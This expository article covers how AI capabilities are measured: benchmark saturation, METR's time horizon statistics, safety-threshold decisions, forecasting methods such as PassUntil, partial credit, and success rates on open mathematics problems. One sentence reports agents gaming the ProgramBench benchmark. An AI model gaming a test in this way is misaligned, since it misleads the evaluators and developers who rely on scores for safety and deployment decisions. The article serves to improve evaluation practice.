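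The figure of nearly half depends on an unusual way of calculating SE. The researchers treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise have tiny errors. Suppose the top five models score between 90% and 92% on 10,000 questions. Treating these as 100 questions gives an index of 0.78, which counts as highly saturated, while using all 10,000 gives an index of practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

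The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. For example, the index is 0.95 if the top five models score between 3% and 5% on 100 very hard questions. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated below the ceiling, so readers need to look at the scores themselves.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference alone was not statistically significant, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error, but using more questions is still sound advice because it helps to separate models with similar scores.

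Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. The four benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as the public ones, though four is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice did not help either. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

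Benchmarks compiled by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that regularly adding new or harder questions can also help, and recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. They don't regard saturation as a failure in itself. If a benchmark is sound and covers a well-defined skill, a score close to its ceiling may just mean models have mastered that skill.

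### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon to avoid the usual cycle in which benchmarks saturate and are replaced. The metric puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time they take people. It is usually quoted for a success rate of 50%. It doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself, and models are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

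The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for most tasks, METR pays skilled people to complete them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

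p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that each model, rather than each problem, has its own slope. METR chooses h and β to make the observed results most likely, and gives a task less weight if there are many similar ones. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

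METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after a correction in March, put the model's time horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6. The formula then gives these success rates.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The suite had 228 tasks, and none took people more than about 30 hours. We would expect the model to succeed more than a third of the time even on the longest task. To see it fail most of the time, METR would have needed tasks that take people weeks. The upper end of the confidence interval (5 to 66 hours) was more than twice as long as the longest task.

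The interval covers a 13-fold range, or 3.7 doublings. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, so the interval spans about 16 months of progress. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

When there are so few hard tasks, results on easy ones can change a model's estimated time horizon in unexpected ways. METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Leaving out the public tasks, on which the model had done especially well, reduced the 50% horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

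Adding tasks can make estimates less uncertain, but it can also change the trend. By January 2026, METR had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties.

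METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five tasks were that long.

Equal ratios of human time also may not represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that they do. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with human time outside that range. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both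 are tenfold increases.

The overall trend seems more reliable than individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in human times, including failed attempts by people. Counting failed human attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but a bias that grows with task length would. The analysis could not test for one possible source of such bias, which is that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks.

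METR released an updated suite in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

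*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a set of tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the set, so the researchers could only place the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour.

### What a saturated safety test can rule out

Developers also use capability tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose anyone able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack could also solve a set of simpler hacking exercises. If a model fails those exercises despite serious efforts to get its best performance, that is good evidence that it can't carry out the attack. If it solves them all, the test can no longer rule out that it could carry out the attack, though it may still lack other skills the attack requires.

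A wide confidence interval can have the same effect before the score reaches the top. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. METR's expanded suite put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours, with an upper limit of 12, so the developer could reasonably conclude that it was below the threshold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also well below 40 hours, but its upper limit was 66. A developer that looked only at the estimates would exempt both models from the extra safeguards, though the test supports doing so only for Opus 4.5.

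Faulty tasks are especially dangerous when benchmark scores inform safety decisions. OpenAI uses capability results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it warns that flawed evaluations can lead to "misrepresenting safety cases", the arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. If 30% of the tasks in a test reject correct solutions, a model that scores 55% has solved about 79% of the sound ones. A developer with a safety threshold of 60% would wrongly conclude that the model was below it. Memorised solutions cause the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is.

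Once a safety test saturates, a developer can replace it with a harder one or assume that the model has the dangerous capability and rely on safeguards. Harder tests can still provide reassurance if models fail them. METR's November update, for instance, was partly about whether AI could speed up AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. That is evidence that models cannot take over this part of research, but it depends on the judgement of a few experts. It is also weak evidence about tasks such as coding, where a program can check the result and models have improved fastest.

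## Measuring progress on problems that no model solves

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may be close to solving it or far from it. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of failing n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate after n failures, which is close to 3/n for more than about 30 attempts.

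| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

Two models that each fail all 100 attempts at a problem may have success rates of 2% and one in a million. Tests of AI agents often allow far fewer attempts because each one is expensive. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending their own code, runs each model four times per task. On 38 of its 69 tasks, no model succeeded, but a model that fails a task four times might still solve it half the time.

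If the 100 failures are on 100 different problems, the 3% limit applies to the average success rate over all problems of that kind. The model might reliably solve three in every hundred and never solve the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A thousand failed attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens would have put the success rate below 0.3%, but only for that limit. Evaluators should try a higher limit before running more attempts.

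### PassUntil

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for gradual improvement in small models whose ordinary scores were near zero. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped the number of attempts at a limit such as 100,000. Unlike pass@k with a fixed k, the method uses few attempts on easy problems and many on hard ones.

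With so few successes, each estimate is rough and tends to be too high. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the average estimate is about seven times the true rate for r = 1 and twice the true rate for r = 2. For r = 1, the overestimate is larger on harder problems, so a model that improves from 0.01% to 1% would, on average, appear to improve about 50-fold instead of 100-fold. Estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias but requires at least two successes.

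Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to forecast the largest. They assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power of model size. The losses add up over the answer, which gives

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants to fit. They tried fitting this formula to the average success rate on each task, and also to each problem separately. Some problems had too few successes to fit, so they used easier problems to learn how loss on the correct answer relates to success, and converted the hard problems' predicted losses into success rates.

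| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs), trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, trained on code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, trained on code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

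The paper's summary highlights the first row, where the error was only 0.05% of the actual rate, but the forecast for Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from emojis, was 19% too high. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so the forecasts were short extrapolations. Still, many of these models would probably have scored zero on the last two tasks in an ordinary test with one attempt per problem.

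Eight further tasks ask models to follow deliberately unnatural patterns. On three of them, one or two of the smallest models had no successes after 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because guessing hides small improvements.

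Making 100,000 attempts at each problem is too expensive for most agent tasks. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks models to rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch, given only the working program and its documentation. One attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 on average. At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost about $380,000 for a single task and about $76 million for all 200.

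### The probability of the correct answer

A researcher can also give the model the problem and its correct answer, then multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. This takes one pass through the model, even if the resulting probability is one in a trillion.

The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers may not provide, and an answer with a fixed wording. A programming task has many correct solutions, and the probability of one of them may be tiny even if the model usually finds another. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can write the same text, such as "123", as several different sequences of tokens. For a reasoning model, the probability of giving the answer immediately may be close to zero even if the model would reach it after several pages of work.

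Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, but models' accuracy on them is still hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. A model is marked correct if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so accuracy also depends on how it divides the remaining probability. A model that gives the correct option 40% is right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has all 60%. The table shows how this could affect a single question as models grow.

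| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 45% | Right |
| 2 | 35% | 45% | 20% | Wrong |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 40% | Right |
| 4 | 45% | 50% | 5% | Wrong |

The probability a model gives the correct option can rise by 5 percentage points with each increase in scale while its answer switches between right and wrong. One study examined five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of questions. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the offered options added up to 100%, only 40% of questions reached that level. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

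These fluctuations don't simply cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is competing with the correct option. The probabilities of correct and wrong options also tend to rise together, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising plausible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each answer option, but don't know whether such trends would extrapolate well. Until someone shows that they do, researchers can use the probability of the correct answer to detect improvement below the floor, but not to predict when accuracy will start to rise.

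### The GPT-4 coding forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast success on problems of different difficulty. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance on HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted the formula

−average of log(success rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants.

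OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by the smaller models' performance. The report plots the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. OpenAI says the other five forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The formula can't include a success rate of zero, because its logarithm is infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It hypothesised that the relation holds for all HumanEval problems, but its forecasts left out the 15 for which this was most doubtful. The result is good evidence that developers can forecast improvement once small models succeed occasionally, but it provides no evidence about problems that small models never solve.

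Averaging the logarithms of success rates also gives hard problems much more weight than an ordinary score does. With success rates of 90% and 0.1% on two problems, the ordinary average is 45%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a success rate of only 3%. Forecasting the score itself requires converting each problem's prediction back into a success rate before averaging.

### Partial credit and milestones

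An agent can do much of a long task correctly and still fail it. *FACET* (2026), which creates tasks for agents working in a computer terminal, reports that runs passed 89.4% of individual checks, but only 20.9% of completed runs passed every check. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps and completed 18.5% of runs. Partial credit can therefore distinguish between models when few or none of them finish a task.

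How much partial credit an agent gets depends heavily on how that credit is defined. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that collect and organise information from the web, uses three kinds of partial credit as well as full success. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), another test of web agents, counts a check as failed if an earlier check it depends on has failed. Suppose a task has three stages with 2, 2 and 16 checks, and an agent passes 2, 0 and 14 of them. The table gives its score under each rule, assuming every check in the third stage depends on the second stage.

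| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Full success only | 0% |
| Share of checks, counting dependent ones as failed | 10% |
| Share of stages with every check passed | 33% |
| Average share of checks passed in each stage | 63% |
| Share of all checks passed | 80% |

A builder who chooses the rule after seeing the results could present the same run as almost finished or barely started.

Results on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, offer some evidence on whether milestones forecast full success. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Models therefore made substantial partial progress before any of them finished, and the one that finished had the highest average.

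But the averages would have been a poor guide to the timing. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the rise in the average from 16 to 22 therefore came from the complete runs. Mythos Preview also failed Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated attack, which targets industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6.

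Near misses on ProgramBench were less useful for predicting which developer's model would solve a task first. None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 did this on none. Less than a week later, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original study used default settings and GPT-5.5 succeeded at higher reasoning settings. At the highest setting, GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 on partial measures, so the same model led on both partial credit and full success once the conditions were similar. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later described agents gaming the benchmark even without internet access, so anyone using these successes to validate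 partial credit should inspect the solutions.

Ranking models by early milestones can put them in the wrong order. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which has 180 tasks with stops that a model must reach in sequence, a Gemini model reached the first stop in 70.0% of tasks and a model called Sol in 67.8%. But Gemini completed only 26.7% of the tasks, while Sol completed 43.9%.

### Multiplying subtasks and giving hints

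Evaluators can also use milestones to estimate the chance of full success. They start the agent at the beginning of each subtask, as if it had finished the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. If an agent passes each of four subtasks 10% of the time, its chance of completing them all in one run is 1 in 10,000. Evaluators would have only a 4% chance of seeing a success in 400 full runs, but with 100 attempts at each subtask, they could estimate the full success rate to within about 60% of its value.

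Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked this method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using ten tasks that models sometimes solved so they could compare the estimates with real success rates. They used 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each subtask. The real rate was within the estimate's 97.5% interval on nine tasks when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer mattered, the real rate was outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because the agent had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones.

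The evaluators also tested a method that uses hints. At each step, the model proposes several continuations, which the evaluators rank by the probability the model gives them. An expert then picks the first that seems helpful. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even the top choice halves the estimate. On a task with ten easy steps that the model would almost always complete by itself, the estimate would be at most one in 1,024. The estimates in the experiment had little relation to the real success rates and were far too low, which is a worse error than being too high when the ability is dangerous.

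A simpler approach is to prepare hints of increasing strength and measure how the success rate changes as the evaluator removes them. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time with three hints, 20% with two and 4% with one, and fails all 100 attempts without any. The log-odds fall by about 1.8 with each hint removed. Extending this trend gives a success rate of 0.7% without hints, which is consistent with 100 failures. But if the last hint reveals the one idea the model can't find, the true rate could be zero. Easier versions of a problem can mislead in the same way if they leave out its hardest part.

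If an agent fails every attempt at every subtask, multiplying its subtask success rates gives only an upper limit on its chance of finishing the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that this limit depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. They reanalysed an evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four subtasks. They asked how many subtask attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the answer is at least 169, and a computer-assisted proof raises this lower bound to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is only 10, because it needs just one success at each subtask, no matter how often it fails in between.

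Multiplying subtask success rates can give the wrong success rate for the full task if success on the subtasks depends on the same thing. Suppose a stolen password works in 10% of campaigns, and the agent passes both of two subtasks when it works and neither when it doesn't. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives 1%, but the agent completes 10% of campaigns. Starting each subtask from a prepared state may also make it easier or harder than it would be after the agent's own earlier work.

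### A step that no model can take

Partial credit may rise smoothly because models improve at every part of a problem except the one that prevents them from solving it. Suppose there are two versions of a task with ten independent steps. In one version all the steps are equally hard, and in the other no model can do the tenth.

| Success rate on each ordinary step | Partial credit, equal steps | Full success, equal steps | Partial credit, impossible tenth step | Full success, impossible tenth step |
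|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 45% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% | 72% | 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 86% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 89% | 0% |

The two partial-credit curves look much the same until the ordinary steps become reliable. Reporting each step separately would show that the success rate on the tenth step stays at zero. But the benchmark's builder can only do this if they know which steps the task requires, and in mathematics the missing step may be an idea that nobody has had.

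*FACET* interprets many of its failed runs as nearly successful, with only a few requirements unmet. Its figures are consistent with this: if every check had an independent 89.4% chance of passing, a run with 14 checks would pass them all only about 21% of the time, even with no special obstacle. Yang and colleagues are more cautious about ProgramBench. They warn that one failed test can reflect a fundamental flaw in a program, and they use the share of tests passed only to compare models. Both interpretations could be right for their own tasks, so a benchmark builder needs evidence, for each kind of task, about whether passing most checks means a run nearly succeeded.

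A substitute measure such as partial credit can be tested on problems that older models never solved, by checking whether it would have predicted which ones newer models solved. Suppose 100 problems were unsolved a year ago, and the best models at the time had partial credit above 80% on 40 of them. Newer models have since solved 20 of those 40 (50%) and 6 of the other 60 (10%). In this example, problems with high partial credit were more likely to be solved within a year. If the two rates had been equal, partial credit would have had no value for forecasting.

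The comparison has to include unsolved problems, because if the builder looks only at the 26 that models solved, every level of partial credit will seem to lead to success. The builder should also choose the measure before looking at later results, then check it on the next generation of models. Hu and colleagues similarly learned the relation between loss and success on easier problems and applied it to harder ones. Their forecasts suggest that this can work over a small increase in model size. However, the problems that models solve last may be of a different kind, on which the old relation fails.

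### Very hard or impossible

Models never solve some problems because a misstated question, a wrong answer key or a hidden test requirement makes them impossible, as with some tasks in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. More attempts can help identify these problems, but not if the model solves the sound ones too rarely. Suppose a benchmark has 50 faulty problems and 150 sound ones that a model solves, on average, once in 1,000 attempts. After 100 attempts at each, about 136 of the sound problems are still unsolved, so 27% of the unsolved problems are faulty. After 10,000 attempts, practically all the unsolved problems are faulty. But if the model solves each sound problem only once in a million attempts, nearly all of them will still be unsolved after 10,000.

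Answer probabilities can also help find wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, better models should assign it a lower probability, and strong models from different developers may agree on another answer. A hard question with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern for a while, as with the question about heat that depends on the word "doesn't", so an expert has to decide which answer is right.

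A test that accepts only a proof of a mathematical statement is impossible to pass if the statement is false. Accepting disproofs solves this, but some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is a well-known example. A model could show that such a statement is undecidable but would get no credit unless the marking rules allowed that answer.

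The best protection against setting an impossible task is a solution that passes the benchmark's own marking. For every ProgramBench task, the original program is such a solution, because the researchers discarded any test that it didn't pass reliably. They also checked all 200 tasks for tests that used undocumented commands and found none. Models can run the original program to see how it behaves, so hidden requirements of that kind can't explain the zero scores.

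A task can still be practically impossible within the time allowed. ProgramBench gave each model up to six hours and 1,000 steps. The largest original program has 2.7 million lines of code, so reproducing its length in six hours would mean writing 125 lines a second. A model might pass the tests with a much shorter program, but nobody has shown that this is possible within the limits. The benchmark's builder can check by giving the strongest model much more time and many more steps. If the model then succeeds, the limits caused the earlier score of zero, but if it fails, we still don't know whether they did.

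## Reporting success rates on unsolved research problems

When a model solves a problem that mathematicians had not been able to solve, its developer usually announces the result. Developers are less likely to list the problems their models failed to solve, so the public knows how many problems were solved but not the success rate. Ten solved problems would be a success rate of 50% if the model tried 20 problems, but 2% if it tried 500. The rate also depends on how the developer chose the problems and how much effort the model put into each.

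A reported count of solved problems can be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems, didn't know about.

### Ten results in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science by an early version of Astra, with a computer-checked proof of each. The advances included new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. OpenAI chose problems whose main result had not improved for at least ten years.

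Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't given the number of failed attempts. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that some attempts had failed but didn't say how many. The only figure in circulation comes from a blog that had heard that OpenAI tried "something like 500 problems", as quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). That would make the success rate about 2%, but nobody has confirmed the 500 figure.

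The cost is also unclear. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The wording quoted by thezvi suggests that this was the total for all ten, or an average of $200 each, but Willison understood it as a limit for each problem. Neither figure includes failed attempts. If OpenAI did try 500 problems and spent as much on each failure as on each success, the cost per solved problem would be $10,000 on the first reading and up to $100,000 on the second.

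Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, which solved five within 24 hours. Two equally good models could each solve 10 of 100 problems with only five in common. Each would then solve half of the other's list, so Fable's result doesn't show that it was half as good as Astra. A fair comparison would give both models the whole pool, including the problems Astra failed, with the same budget.

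### The source of the 45% figure

On 8 September OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company again did not report the number of attempts.

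*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a separate success rate of 45% for this model, which it attributes to OpenAI's earlier announcement, with a link to a post on X by Elliot Glazer. The figure most likely comes from a chart that OpenAI released with the Navier–Stokes result. According to a Chinese news report, Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), the chart shows a best success rate of nearly 48% on a selected set of open problems, about three times Astra's best result. The two figures may differ because they come from different versions of the model or from runs with different amounts of computation.

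Yicai doesn't say how many problems are in the set or how OpenAI selected them. If the company wanted to track a model's progress during training, it had good reason to choose problems in the informative band, where models sometimes succeed. Astra's implied score of about 16% would fit that purpose. We can't infer from a 45% rate on such a set how the model would do on open problems in general.

The Navier–Stokes result shows why effort matters too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an attempt on every Millennium problem that was still open and a few other important problems. After the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI also combined useful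 ideas from different groups and passed them back to the agents.

The agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. They put less effort into the other Millennium problems because those had looked less promising. It would therefore be misleading to treat this work as one success in six equal attempts.

### 372 families from about 4,000 problems

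On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, and this time it said how many problems the model had attempted. thezvi (2026) reports that the model worked on about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt each. The prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Another lowers the exponent in the best known upper limit on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25.

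Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. However, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Counting only the full solutions lowers the rate to about 5.9%.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A family with a full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A family with a full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
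| Any published family | 372 | 9.3% |
| Any manuscript | 722 | 18.1% |

None of these is a clean success rate, because families and manuscripts don't match problems one to one. A family might answer several of the 4,000 problems, and a proof might need several manuscripts. For example, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which concerns whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, relies on two other new results in the release. If each family answered 1.5 problems on average, the model would have made progress on 558 of the 4,000, or 14%.

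OpenAI may also have left out successes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company described the manuscripts as solutions to open problems or significant progress on them. Correct but minor results may not have met that standard, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't explain how the company decided what to publish. If OpenAI held back 200 minor solutions, the success rate would rise from 9.3% to 14.3%.

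The results contain a hint of this kind of selection. Leech and colleagues note that the release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as most important, or 18%. If the model tried all 500 and each of the 90 belongs to a different family, it produced 282 families from the other 3,500 problems, a rate of 8%. We expect more important problems to be harder on average, so a higher rate on them is surprising. Leaving out minor results would produce this pattern, but so would a ranking that had little to do with difficulty.

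Hindustan Times (2026) notes that OpenAI released no data on which problems the model failed to solve, and that such data would help outsiders assess the model's limits. Without it, we can't tell whether the model failed mostly on the hardest problems, on particular subjects, or more or less at random. Other developers also can't run their models on the same 4,000 problems for comparison.

The reported computation also leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI says that the average result used about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts used the same amount, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each published family. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours costs $100 to $1,000, which would put the full cost at about $1,100 to $11,000 per family. Failed attempts may have used more, since a model that finds a proof can stop early. The result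 about the Riemann zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure, so it shouldn't count towards that procedure's success rate.

The low success rate does not make the model's proofs less valuable. The pool also included famous problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so OpenAI could expect most attempts to fail. Adding more of these problems would lower the success rate without changing the model's ability. If 1,000 of the 4,000 problems could not be solved in a three-hour attempt, the success rate on the other 3,000 would be 12.4%.

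A difference between the problem sets could explain why the success rate fell from 45% in September to 9.3% in October. Suppose about a fifth of the 4,000 October problems were like those in the September set and the model had no chance on the rest. If it solved 45% of the problems that were like September's, it would score about 9.3% overall. The drop is therefore no evidence that the model got worse or that the earlier figure was wrong.

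### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Choosing the problems before testing the models gives a more reliable measure of success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called for a set of open problems, chosen in advance, on which every failure would count. Epoch AI had already built such a set, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the set is partly meant to provide a denominator, because impressive single results don't show how common such successes are.

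Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians sorts them into four tiers by the significance of a solution.

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as a typical piece of work |
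| Major advance | Most people in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians in any area would want to know about it |

The tiers measure significance, not difficulty. For the pilot version, contributors also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, but they generally warned that these might be no better than noise.

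A program has to be able to check every answer. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a rare kind of symmetry. Nobody has found one, but a computer can quickly check any candidate. This makes marking easy and consistent, but it favours problems whose answer is a specific object or algorithm, mostly in combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at such problems. The set also excludes much of mathematics. Only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs, which this kind of program usually can't check.

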